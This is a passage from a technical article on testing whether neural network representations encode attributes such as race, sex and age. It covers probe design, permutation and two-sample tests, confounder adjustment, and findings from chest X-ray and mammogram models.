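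A simple probe can succeed even if the network has learned nothing about the attribute. Kutluozen and colleagues passed two hidden variables through fixed random functions and then through an untrained neural network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly. A wide enough layer computes so many functions of the input that some weighted sum of them approximates almost any smooth target.

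*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) shows how much the choice between the two kinds of probe can matter. The study removed from several models' representations everything that a linear formula could predict from a material's chemical composition, then tested whether average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, could still be predicted. A linear probe found nothing, but a method that combines many decision trees explained 68% to 95% of the variance. The paper considers the tree-based scores inflated and recommends linear probes for such data. For the question of whether the representation still depends on composition, however, the tree-based result was correct, because removing the linear part had left nonlinear traces.

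The strongest probe is the best choice for detecting an encoding, provided that its score comes from independent held-out cases. No probe can predict an attribute from vectors that are statistically independent of it. Hewitt and Liang's random tags were predictable on new text only because the same words appeared in both training and test data. A simple probe tests whether the attribute is also easy to read, so reporting both scores is useful.

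### What a negative result shows

When a probe scores near chance, it has failed to find the attribute at one layer, for one set of inputs, with the available data. It may have had too few training cases. With 1,024 dimensions and a δ of 0.5, for example, the difference-of-means probe trained on 3,000 cases has an AUC of only 0.56, although the best possible is 0.64. Training on increasing fractions of the data helps diagnose this. If the held-out score is still rising when the probe trains on all the data, more cases would probably raise it further. A flat curve near chance is less informative, since a probe may improve very little over the first few hundred cases.

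The probe may also be the wrong kind. The linear probe for sex on MedCLIP, for example, missed most of what a small neural network could decode. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) tests for this problem by using stronger probes. Linear probes on DINOv3 predicted physical properties less accurately in intense cases than in moderate ones. When the researchers tried a two-layer neural network and a small transformer, the errors were still substantially higher in intense cases. The limits of the linear probe are therefore unlikely to explain the result, though another kind of probe might still do better.

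When a linear probe fails to predict an attribute, the outputs of a later linear classifier can still reveal it. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) show this with the four-cluster arrangement in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. No linear classifier can predict the colour directly, but a linear classifier with four outputs can predict which cluster a point belongs to, and the cluster determines the colour. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a later classifier with only two outputs cannot leak the attribute this way.

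A negative result is most informative when several kinds of probe fail on plenty of data and the same procedure succeeds on an attribute of known, similar strength. Such an attribute can be created by adding a small artificial shift to the vectors of a random half of the cases and increasing it until the probes detect it. If they reliably detect a shift with a δ of 0.5 spread over all the dimensions, they would probably have detected a real shift of the same form and size, though they could still miss a curved or more complicated encoding.

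## How can a weak encoding be told from chance and from a confounder?

A probe with an AUC of 0.53 on 1,000 held-out cases may have detected a weak encoding, but the score could also be due to chance or to a confounder, meaning another property that correlates with the attribute. More data can show whether the score is due to chance, but not which property the probe detects, because a confounder's effect also becomes significant in a large enough sample.

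### How far a score strays by chance

Suppose a researcher has trained a probe, fixed its weights, and scored $n_1$ held-out cases from one group and $n_2$ from the other. If the vectors carry no information about the attribute, every ordering of the scores is equally likely. The AUC then scatters around 0.5 with a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{12\,n_1 n_2}}.$$

With 500 cases per group, the standard error of the AUC at chance is 0.018. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, an AUC is significant if it is more than 1.645 standard errors above 0.5, which here means above 0.530. A probe whose true AUC is exactly 0.530 would pass half the time. The chance of passing is the test's *power*. A power of 80% requires a true AUC of about 0.545 with 500 cases per group, or 0.514 with 5,000. Under the normal model, these AUCs correspond to separations of 0.16 and 0.05 standard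 deviations along the probe's direction.

As a rule of thumb, detecting an AUC of 0.5 + ε takes about 1/ε² held-out cases per group, so an AUC of 0.51 takes about 10,000. The size of the smaller group matters most. If 1,000 held-out cases include only 50 from one group, the standard error is 0.042 and the AUC has to reach 0.60 to be detected.

A score that isn't significant doesn't rule out an encoding. If a probe's measured AUC is 0.51 with 500 cases per group, its true AUC could easily be 0.54.

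The usual 90/10 split between training and test cases is better for building a good classifier than for testing whether an encoding exists, because it leaves few cases for the test. With 3,000 labelled cases, 1,024 uncorrelated dimensions and a δ of 0.5, a difference-of-means probe trained on 90% of the cases has an expected AUC of 0.553, but the result on the remaining 300 is significant just 48% of the time. Training on half the cases lowers the expected AUC to 0.541 but raises the power to about 85%. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing*, split their data equally for this reason.

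### Shuffling the labels

The standard error above applies to a fixed probe and independent cases. A *permutation test* gets the chance distribution from the data instead. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels among the cases, which breaks any link between label and vector, and recalculates the score each time. The p-value is the share of all scores, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real one. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

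Kim and colleagues describe two versions of the permutation test for classifiers. In the *half-permutation* test, the researcher trains the probe once and shuffles only the held-out labels. In the *full-permutation* test, the researcher shuffles all the labels and trains a new probe each time. Both keep the rate of false alarms at the chosen level. Half-permutation takes much less computation, but full-permutation may have more power. Full-permutation also suits cross-validation, where the scores aren't independent because every case is used for both training and testing.

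Labels have to be shuffled by patient rather than by scan, so that each patient's scans keep a common label. The CheXpert test set that Glocker and colleagues used has 38,240 scans from 12,866 patients, or about three per patient. If every patient had three scans with identical scores, treating the scans as independent would understate the standard error by a factor of √3, and a one-sided test at the 5% level would have a false-positive rate of 17%.

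*Refit the Probe* (2026) runs an equivalent control on small networks that track a changing state through a sequence. Labels at neighbouring positions are related, so the control gives each sequence the whole series of labels from another sequence. In a task about whether a count is odd or even, probes trained on these shuffled labels had average accuracies between 49.8% and 50.2%, against a baseline of 50%. Probes trained on the real labels were at least 99.97% accurate.

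### Many attributes and many layers

Testing 10 attributes at 12 layers gives 120 results. If the network encodes none of the attributes, about six results will be significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides this level by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.04% here. With 500 cases per group, the smallest AUC that a researcher can detect with 80% power rises from 0.545 to 0.576. Keeping it at 0.545 would take nearly three times as many cases.

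The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure is less strict when several encodings are real. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results instead of the chance of any false alarm. It also remains valid however the tests depend on each other, which is useful because neighbouring layers of a network tend to give similar results. Glocker and colleagues used it for their comparisons of patient groups.

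Another option is to shuffle the labels, probe all 12 layers with the same shuffled labels and record the highest AUC. Repeating this with new shuffles shows how high the best layer's AUC gets by chance, which is the right comparison for a paper that reports only its best layer.

### Why perfect training accuracy can be worthless

A linear probe fits the training labels perfectly if it can solve

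$$w^\top h_i + b = a_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,n,$$

where each label $a_i$ is 1 or −1. This is a system of $n$ equations with $d+1$ unknowns, so unless some of the vectors are redundant it has a solution for any labels at all when $n \le d+1$. A linear probe on 1,024 numbers can therefore sort 1,025 cases perfectly by a coin toss. A theorem of Thomas Cover's extends the result: with 2,050 cases, a random set of equally likely labels is still perfectly separable half the time.

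When training accuracy is 100% for both the real and the shuffled labels, a permutation test on it can't distinguish an encoding from chance. When there are plenty of cases, researchers can use training accuracy as a test statistic if they compare it with training accuracy on shuffled labels. In Kim and colleagues' simulations with 200 dimensions and 200 cases per group, this test had slightly less power than one based on held-out accuracy. In other simulations with few dimensions, it tended to have more.

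### Tests that compare the groups directly

An encoding is a difference between $p(h \mid a=0)$ and $p(h \mid a=1)$, which *two-sample tests* are designed to detect. Many of these tests don't use a probe.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test works on one number at a time. For every cut-off, it compares the share of each group that falls below it, and takes the largest gap. It can detect differences in spread and shape as well as in the mean. Glocker and colleagues applied it to the first four principal components of their X-ray model, and *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) did the same with another model. The test cannot detect differences outside the components it examines. In the earlier example with three numbers, it would find nothing on the first two components, although the groups are 6 standard deviations apart on the third.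 Even testing every coordinate may miss an encoding, as in the earlier example with four clusters at the corners of a square, where both colours have the same distribution on each axis.

Hotelling's $T^2$ uses all the dimensions together. It is the squared separation calculated from the sample, multiplied by a factor for the sample size:

$$T^2 = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,(\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_0)^\top\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,(\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_0).$$

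Because it divides by the covariance, it can find a shift in a direction with very little variance. It compares only means, so it would miss the four clusters. It also needs more cases than dimensions, because otherwise the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares similarities between pairs of points. If $x$ and $x'$ come from one group and $y$ and $y'$ from the other,

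$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

where the kernel $k$ is a measure of similarity, often $\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\gamma^2)$. *Energy distance* does the same with distances:

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x-y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert x-x'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert y-y'\rVert.$$

With a suitable kernel, both measures are zero only if the two distributions are identical, so with enough data they can detect any difference, including the four clusters. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, explain that the kernel and distance approaches are closely related because each such kernel has a matching distance that gives the same value.

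The *classifier two-sample test* turns a probe into a formal test. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) label the cases by group, shuffle and split them, train a classifier on one part, measure its accuracy on the other, and calculate a p-value. If the groups are equally common and have the same distribution, accuracy on $m$ held-out cases varies around 0.5 with a standard error of $1/(2\sqrt{m})$. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested the method on research papers from different topics, using between 138 and 394 test papers. A small neural network detected the difference every time for all five pairs of topics, while the standard MMD test detected it between 88% and 100% of the time.

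Accuracy discards information because it records only whether each case falls on the right side of the cut-off. In the normal model with a small δ, accuracy requires 1.5 times as many held-out cases as the AUC to detect the same separation. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) instead uses the classifier's predicted probabilities, so its test approximates the likelihood ratio test.

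AUC can also miss differences between groups, because it is a rescaled Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic, which measures whether one group's scores tend to be higher. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared normal data with heavier-tailed data that had the same mean and variance. The Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test did worst, and their neural network test was among the best. Unlike a linear score, a network can learn to give high scores to both extremes.

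| Test | Compares | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on one component | the full distribution of one number | anything on other components or visible only in combinations |
| Hotelling's $T^2$ | mean vectors, allowing for covariance | groups with equal means |
| MMD, energy distance | similarities or distances between all pairs | small shifts in low-variance directions; some nonlinear differences in high dimensions |
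| Classifier test | whatever the classifier can learn | patterns the classifier can't represent or has too few cases to learn |

A researcher can also adapt these tests to a continuous attribute such as age by building two datasets. One pairs each vector with the patient's real age, and the other pairs it with the age of a randomly chosen patient. If a classifier can distinguish the real pairs from the random ones, the representation encodes age.

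### Power in high dimensions

Reddi and colleagues argue that MMD and energy distance got their reputation for working well in high dimensions partly because they were tested on easy problems. In one widely cited experiment, the group means differed in every added dimension, so the groups moved further apart with each one. Reddi and colleagues propose keeping the KL divergence between the groups constant instead. For two normal groups with the same covariance, this divergence is δ²/2, so keeping it constant means holding δ fixed.

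They then simulated two normal groups with a δ of 1 and added dimensions in which the groups did not differ. The power of MMD fell for every kernel width they tried. MMD shrinks as these dimensions are added, so it becomes harder to detect even though the error in estimating it does not grow. Energy distance behaves similarly. In the 768-dimensional example with a δ of 1.39, it is about 0.05, compared with a typical distance between points of 39.

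Unequal variances make a weak encoding even harder to detect with MMD and energy distance because, unlike Hotelling's test, they don't rescale the directions. In the example with three numbers, the clean split in the third number adds only 0.36 to a typical squared distance of 202.

The guarantee of detecting any difference can also fail in practice. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) studies a related test of whether two high-dimensional vectors are independent. If the vectors depend on each other only nonlinearly, with no correlation between their individual components, the test detects the dependence no more often than it gives false positives.

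Some loss of power is unavoidable. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, an earlier version of Kim and colleagues' paper, give the best worst-case power that any test can have for two normal groups of $n$ cases each. For a weak signal it is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(-z_\alpha + \frac{n\,\delta^2}{\sqrt{8d}}\right),$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% level. With δ fixed, the number of cases therefore has to grow faster than √d for the power to approach 1. Learning to predict the label well takes a number of cases that grows with $d$ itself.

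Showing that an encoding exists can take far less data than decoding it accurately or seeing it in a PCA plot. With 1,024 dimensions, isotropic noise and a δ of 1, the best test needs about 470 cases in total to detect the difference with 80% power. A difference-of-means probe needs about 4,100 training cases to reach an AUC of 0.69, where the highest possible is 0.76. PCA needs about 16,400 cases before its first component starts to align with the direction that separates the groups.

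Kim and colleagues worked out how much power a researcher loses by testing with a classifier's accuracy. For several linear classifiers, the formula for power is the same as for the corresponding version of Hotelling's test, except that the signal term is multiplied by 1/√π, or about 0.56. Accuracy does relatively better when the data have heavy tails. For the earlier example with 1,024 uncorrelated dimensions, 3,000 cases and a δ of 0.5, the approximate power of different tests at the 5% level is:

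| Test | Power |
|---|---|
| Hotelling's $T^2$, covariance known | 98% |
| Hotelling's $T^2$, covariance estimated | 93% |
| AUC of a difference-of-means probe, half the cases held out | 85% |
| Accuracy of the same probe, half held out | 72% |
| AUC of the same probe, a tenth held out | 48% |
| Accuracy of the same probe, a tenth held out | 37% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on the first principal component | 5% |

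The 5% in the last row is just the false-alarm rate, because δ is far below the threshold at which PCA finds the direction.

Hotelling's test does well here because the groups differ only in their means and there are about three times as many cases as dimensions. Kim and colleagues show that the test is optimal when there are few dimensions relative to cases, but loses power when there are similar numbers of each. They recommend a specialised test if researchers can specify in advance how the groups might differ, and a flexible classifier if the data are plentiful and complex and the difference is hard to specify. They also prove that if a classifier's true accuracy stays above chance by some fixed amount, the power of a test based on it approaches 1 as data accumulate. Researchers can sensibly use the same vectors to run Hotelling's test for shifts in the mean and a nonlinear classifier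 for other differences, then correct for running two tests.

### Testing the mix of labels among neighbours

Genomics researchers face the same problem with batches, because cells processed on different days can differ for technical reasons. Analysts used to check for this by colouring a PCA or t-SNE plot by batch. Büttner and colleagues (2019) judged such plots insufficient and introduced the k-nearest-neighbour batch effect test, or kBET, in *A test metric for assessing single-cell RNA-seq batch correction*. For each cell in a random sample, kBET uses a chi-squared test to compare the mix of batches among the cell's nearest neighbours with the mix in the whole dataset. The result is the share of neighbourhoods whose mix differs significantly from that of the whole dataset. If the batches are well mixed, this share is close to the test's false-alarm rate.

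kBET improves on a plot because it uses the original distances and gives a number, but like t-SNE it depends on neighbours. In the 768-dimensional example, a point's 15 nearest neighbours include on average only 0.3 more with its own label than expected by chance. No test on a single neighbourhood could reliably detect that, so the share of failures would stay near the false-alarm rate.

Pooling the neighbourhoods can reveal information about the label that is too weak to see in any single neighbourhood or in a plot. The 2,000 points have 30,000 neighbours in total, and about 52% of these share their point's label. If the labels were random, this share would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of at most 0.4 percentage points, so 52% is clearly significant. Kim and colleagues list nearest-neighbour tests of this kind among the older two-sample methods.

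### The same patient in training and test data

A highly significant score can still be misleading if the training and test data overlap. Suppose each patient has three scans that lie closer to each other than to any other patient's scans, and a researcher puts a random 80% of all scans in the training set. About 96% of the test scans then have at least one scan from the same patient in the training set. If each patient's label were decided by a coin toss, a nearest-neighbour probe would predict it with about 98% accuracy, although the representation contains no general information about the label.

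The control is a *grouped split*, which keeps all of a patient's scans in the same part of the data. Glocker and colleagues split both of their datasets this way. In their study of a second X-ray model, they also repeated their two-sample tests with one scan per patient, and the conclusions did not change. A probe that predicts camera model, for example, may need a split grouped by scene instead of by patient, because several photographs of one scene can share a camera. The coin toss is also a useful check on the split, which has a leak if a probe can predict random labels assigned to whole patients.

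### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang apply the same idea to words, using random tags drawn in proportion to how common the real parts of speech are. A probe can predict these tags only by memorising them for words it saw in training, so its highest possible score, apart from lucky guesses, is the share of test words that also appear in the training data. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

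Hewitt and Liang also tested probes that predict which other word in the sentence each word depends on. In the control version, they randomly assigned each word to always point to itself, to the first word in the sentence or to the last. A neural network probe with one hidden layer was right 92.3% of the time on the real task and 93.0% on the control version, so its selectivity was negative.

Dropout, the usual way of limiting such probes, did not reliably raise their selectivity. For parts of speech, shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Voita and Titov argue that description length makes this tuning unnecessary. They used the default settings of a probe that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity.

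The meaning of selectivity is disputed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation really encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the underlying assumption that a representation can't contain information about random labels. Its own probe, which prompts a language model, was 74% accurate on random tags. It would therefore rank as the least selective probe in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The objection is correct under the definition of encoding used here. If a vector identifies the word, and the word determines the tag, then the vector carries information about the tag. A control task measures how much of a probe's score could come from recognising words and memorising their labels.

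Control tasks can't always rank probes. If X-rays are split by patient, no patient appears in both the training and test sets, so a random label for each patient is unpredictable and every probe scores at chance. That result only confirms that the split is sound.

### What an untrained network keeps

Some attributes are so easy to read from the input that almost any transformation preserves them. A probe may recover the hospital from an X-ray model because one hospital's images are brighter, and a network with random weights would preserve much of that difference. To check for this, researchers can run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores as well, the encoding is real, but training didn't make the attribute easier to decode. Glocker and colleagues compared their disease detector with an untrained copy and a network trained only on everyday photographs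 to find out what the detector had learned.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can also hide a real effect of training. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained network that received the same word vectors. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy on ELMo and 96.3% on the untrained network, which makes training seem to add almost nothing. But when each distinct word was assigned a random tag, the probe predicted the tags with 65% accuracy on ELMo and 76% on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words, while the probe on ELMo relied more on what ELMo had learned. They also cite Zhang and Bowman, who had found that trained networks clearly beat untrained ones when the probe had less training data.

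A fair comparison needs several random initialisations, and the researcher should tune each probe separately. A fixed penalty can make a low-variance representation look much poorer than it is, as happened with the untrained DINOv3 model. The researcher should also test the difference between the two networks' scores directly, for example by repeatedly resampling patients and recalculating the difference each time, because one significant score and one non-significant score don't show that the two differ.

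Even simpler baselines include a probe on the raw pixels or on a list of the words in a sentence. They show how high a probe can score without any network.

### Correlated attributes

In CheXpert, Black patients are on average 56 years old and White patients 64, with a standard deviation of 17 years in both groups. The means differ by 0.47 standard deviations, so if ages are roughly normal, age alone predicts race with an AUC of 0.63. A probe for race would reach the same AUC on a representation that encoded age perfectly and nothing else about the patient, and with thousands of patients the p-value against chance would be tiny. That p-value would not show whether the representation carries information about race beyond what age explains, which is usually what a researcher wants to know.

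One solution is to match the groups. Glocker and colleagues resampled their test set with replacement until the racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and rates of disease. A probe that used only age would score 0.5 on such a set. It is better to balance the training data as well, because a probe trained on unbalanced data may put weight on age rather than on weaker signals specific to race.

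Matching reduces the effective sample size. If two groups have normally distributed ages whose means are $s$ standard deviations apart, reweighting one group to match the other leaves it with about $e^{-s^2}$ of its original effective size. That is 80% at 0.47 standard deviations but only about 2% at 2, where a few unusual patients determine the result.

Another solution is to shuffle labels only among cases with the same value of the confounder. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on the internal states of language models as they reason step by step. The probes predict whether *patching* (copying a state into another run of the model) will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone.

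The study therefore uses two controls. One gives every state at a given position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the effect of position and removes everything else. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUC than their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.28 for one language model and 0.26 for the other, so position alone can't explain their scores. The same method works for X-rays if the researcher shuffles race labels among patients of the same age.

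*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) builds the adjustment into a classifier test. Let $x$ be the confounder and let $r(x)$ be the ratio of its density in group 1 to its density in group 2. For a classifier $c$ that guesses the group from both $x$ and $h$, the adjusted accuracy is

$$\tfrac12\,P_1\bigl(c = 1\bigr) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_2\bigl[r(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{c = 2\}\bigr],$$

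where the subscripts show which group the cases come from. If the groups differ only in $x$, this equals one half for every classifier, however well it predicts the group from $x$. An adjusted accuracy above one half therefore shows that the vectors differ between patients with the same $x$. In practice, the researcher has to estimate $r(x)$, and errors in it can produce a false alarm. The paper sets aside a larger sample for estimating the ratio to limit this risk.

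Not every correlated property is a confounder to remove. Men have larger chests than women on average, so a probe may recognise sex partly from size. Matching men and women by chest size would remove a real part of how the X-rays differ by sex. Whether to match depends on the research question. In a privacy study, any way of inferring the patient's sex matters, whereas researchers studying what a network learned may want to exclude the obvious ones.

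### The limits of adjusting for a confounder

A *conditional independence test* checks whether a vector carries information about an attribute beyond what a third property provides. Shah and Peters (2020) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no such test works without assumptions about the distribution when the third property is continuous. If a test keeps false alarms to 5% for every possible distribution, it can't detect any real dependence more than 5% of the time.

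A test can never conclude that a vector carries information about race beyond age if it must rule out every way that age could explain both. Suppose a hospital recorded age to unlimited precision. No two patients would have exactly the same age, and the later decimal places could in principle determine both a patient's race and the patient's vector. In any finite sample, this would look the same as a vector that carries information about race beyond age.

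Researchers therefore have to assume that small differences in the confounder have small effects. Shah and Peters propose a test that makes this assumption explicit. It predicts the attribute and each number in the vector from the confounder, then checks whether the errors for the attribute are correlated with the errors for each number. The test is valid if both predictions become accurate fast enough as the data grow, which a researcher can partly check. The test detects only linear relationships between the errors, so it can miss curved ones.

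A confounder with few values, such as which of two machines took the image, is easier to control for because many patients share each value and the researcher can shuffle labels among those patients. Something like image quality is harder because it has many aspects that nobody recorded, and these can still produce the same false alarm after the researcher adjusts for the recorded ones.

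## What was found when the same models were plotted and probed?

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to identify a patient's race from an X-ray, with AUCs of up to 0.99. Radiologists had widely believed that nobody could do this. Other researchers then checked whether networks built for different purposes also encode race, sex and age, and several plotted and probed the same representations.

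### Race in medical images

Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict self-reported race from chest X-rays, using three collections of images. Networks trained on one collection had AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on held-out images from the same collection, and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other two. The approach also worked on mammograms (AUC 0.81) and neck X-rays (about 0.92).

No simple proxy explained these scores. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, the list of diagnoses with at most 0.61, and breast density combined with age with 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. In one control, training a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases lowered the AUC a lot, to 0.75. Either the loss of disease as a clue or a smaller training set could explain the drop.

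The signal was also hard to locate. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which include bone, left the AUC at 0.94 or above. One ninth of an image was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. Networks still performed well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays, and did better than chance even at a resolution of 4 × 4 pixels. An attribute that leaves traces all over an image could plausibly be encoded as small shifts in many of a network's numbers, which a plot tends to miss.

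An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues found a lower AUC of 0.66 on X-rays from 1,296 patients, with a wide confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.79. Gichoya and colleagues, who cite this study, suggest that its use of transfer learning, in which a network first trains on other datasets, may have lowered the score.

People do much worse than a probe at reading some of these attributes from the images. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, showed 480 chest X-rays to three radiologists with more than ten years of experience. The radiologists judged sex fairly well, age much less well, and race only slightly better than chance. A linear probe on CheXzero, a model that matches X-rays with text, had an AUC of 0.92 for recognising women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients.

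Gichoya's team trained networks with race labels, but a network trained only to detect disease has no such labels and might retain no information about race. According to Glocker and colleagues, Gichoya's team also decoded race from a disease detector's representation and concluded that such models might use race in their decisions. Glocker and colleagues examined that conclusion with both plots and probes.

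### Disease detectors whose plots hide sex and race

Their main model was the DenseNet-121 described earlier, trained on CheXpert. They plotted the first four principal components of its 1,024-number representation and also made a t-SNE plot. Each plot showed 3,000 patients, 1,000 from each of three racial groups, drawn from the test set matched for age and disease.

In the plots, the first component separated patients by disease label, as one would expect from a network trained on those labels. Younger patients also grouped together, near the patients with no disease. Glocker and colleagues saw no obvious pattern for sex or race in any of the plots.

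Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the same four components found no significant difference between men and women (corrected p-values of 1.00, 0.25, 1.00 and 0.15). For race, the tests detected more differences than the researchers had seen in the plots. Asian and Black patients differed on the first two components, Black and White patients on the second, and White and Asian patients on the third.

Linear probes on the same representation did far better, predicting sex with an AUC above 0.90. For race, the AUC was 0.78 for identifying White patients, 0.78 for Black patients and 0.80 for Asian patients.

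The tests also limit how much of the encoding of sex the plotted components can contain. With 3,000 patients, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation between men and women on any one component would very probably have been significant. If the components are uncorrelated within each sex, their squared separations add up, so four such shifts would give

$$4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.25.$$

Under the normal model, an AUC of 0.90 requires a squared separation of about 3.3. The four components therefore contain less than a tenth of the probe's squared separation, and the other 1,020 components contain the rest. Yet Glocker and colleagues report in their later study of a chest X-ray foundation model that the first three components alone explain more than 53% of the variance. By this estimate, sex accounts for little of the variance in the disease detector's representation, even though a probe decodes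 it well.

Much of this information does not come from training on X-rays. Glocker and colleagues repeated the race probe on networks with the same architecture but different training:

| Training of the network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease labels, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease labels, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
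| None (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained only on White patients had no differences between racial groups to learn from, and the ImageNet network had not been trained on X-rays. The race probe still reached about the same AUC with both as with the main model. Its AUC was lower with the random network. The high AUCs show that the representation encodes race, but they are not evidence that the disease detector learned anything about race in training. The results were similar with a second dataset, MIMIC-CXR, and with a second architecture.

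Khara, Trivedi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, found a similar mismatch in mammograms. Dense breast tissue raises the risk of cancer and makes tumours harder to see, so they trained networks to sort mammograms into four density categories. They trained one network on images from Black women, one on images from White women and one on both. The full dataset had 451,642 images from 23,057 women.

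In t-SNE plots of all three networks, the points changed gradually from low to high density. Coloured by race, they showed no grouping. New final layers trained to distinguish Black from White women on the frozen networks had these AUCs:

- 0.81 for the network trained on Black women
- 0.83 for the network trained on White women
- 0.79 for the network trained on both

The network trained on both groups had the lowest score, so exposure to racial differences in training did not make race easier to decode. The density categories cannot explain the scores either. White women in the test set had somewhat denser breasts on average, but based on the counts that Khara and colleagues report, a classifier using density category alone would have an AUC of only about 0.57.

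### Networks whose plots do show sex and race

Both teams have evidence that PCA and t-SNE can show attributes like sex and race. Glocker and colleagues trained another DenseNet-121 on the same patients to predict disease, sex and race together. In its PCA plots, the first component clearly separated men from women. Disease showed best on the second component, and race mostly on the third and fourth. Patients of the same sex, race and disease status also formed local groups in the t-SNE plot. The network detected disease about as well as the original model.

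The jointly trained network also predicted the attributes better than the probes on the disease detector did. Its average AUC was about 0.07 higher for sex and 0.17 higher for race. For race, the AUC rose from about 0.79 to 0.96. Under the normal model, this corresponds to an increase in the separation δ from 1.1 to 2.5, past the value of 2 at which a gap can first appear. Race was therefore weaker in the disease detector in both senses, because it accounted for less of the variance and a linear probe decoded it less well.

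Khara and colleagues trained a network from scratch to predict race from mammograms. It had an AUC of 0.95, and its t-SNE plot clearly separated Black from White women. When they coloured the same plot by breast density, no obvious pattern appeared. Mammograms carry information about both race and density, but each t-SNE plot clearly showed only the attribute that its network had learned to predict.

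An attribute can become visible without training on its labels. In their second study, Glocker and colleagues examined a proprietary foundation model, a general-purpose network that others can adapt to their own tasks. Its developers had trained it first on everyday photographs, then to distinguish normal from abnormal chest X-rays, using more than 800,000 images, most of them from India. Glocker and colleagues ran the CheXpert test images through this model and used the disease detector from their first study as the baseline.

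This time the plots showed clear shifts between men and women on all four components, and the shifts were statistically significant (p ≤ 0.0013). The first three components gave 12 comparisons per model, one for sex and three for race on each component. Ten were significant in the foundation model and four in the baseline. These three components explained 37% of the variance in the foundation model and more than 53% in the baseline.

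Glocker and colleagues conclude that the foundation model encodes protected characteristics more strongly than the baseline. The tests support this for the leading components, but they did not train a probe for sex or race on the foundation model. The baseline showed no difference between men and women on any of the four components, yet a probe decoded sex from it with an AUC above 0.90. The two models could therefore carry the same amount of information about sex and differ only in how much of their variance sex accounts for.

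That difference could still matter. Disease detectors built on the foundation model performed worse overall than the baseline and had larger gaps between patient groups. On a measure that combines true and false positives, their scores were 6.8% to 7.8% below their average for women when ruling out disease, and 10.7% to 11.6% below it for Black patients when detecting pleural effusion. The study does not establish that the shifts in the components caused these gaps.

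### Six models and three kinds of probe

Sourget and colleagues compared plots and probes on six published models, more than anyone else discussed here. All six match chest X-rays with text and are based on CLIP, a method that trains an image network and a text network to give matching pairs similar vectors. The researchers used 8,950 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR whose reports had a findings section.

In the PCA plots, four of the six models had a pronounced gap between image vectors and text vectors. No clear pattern appeared for sex, race or age. Sourget and colleagues remark that one might conclude from such plots that the information is absent. They had a reason to doubt it, because the models detected disease less well in some age groups than in others. So they trained three kinds of probe on the image vectors, with these average AUCs:

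| Model | Linear probe: sex / race / age | Nearest neighbours: sex / race / age | Neural network: sex / race / age |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedImageInsight | 0.98 / 0.78 / 0.87 | 0.82 / 0.62 / 0.77 | 0.97 / 0.80 / 0.84 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.97 / 0.82 / 0.84 | 0.89 / 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.97 / 0.80 / 0.80 |
| Biovil | 0.79 / 0.45 / 0.76 | 0.62 / 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.88 / 0.70 / 0.77 |
| CheXzero | 0.75 / 0.66 / 0.76 | 0.65 / 0.53 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 0.69 / 0.78 |
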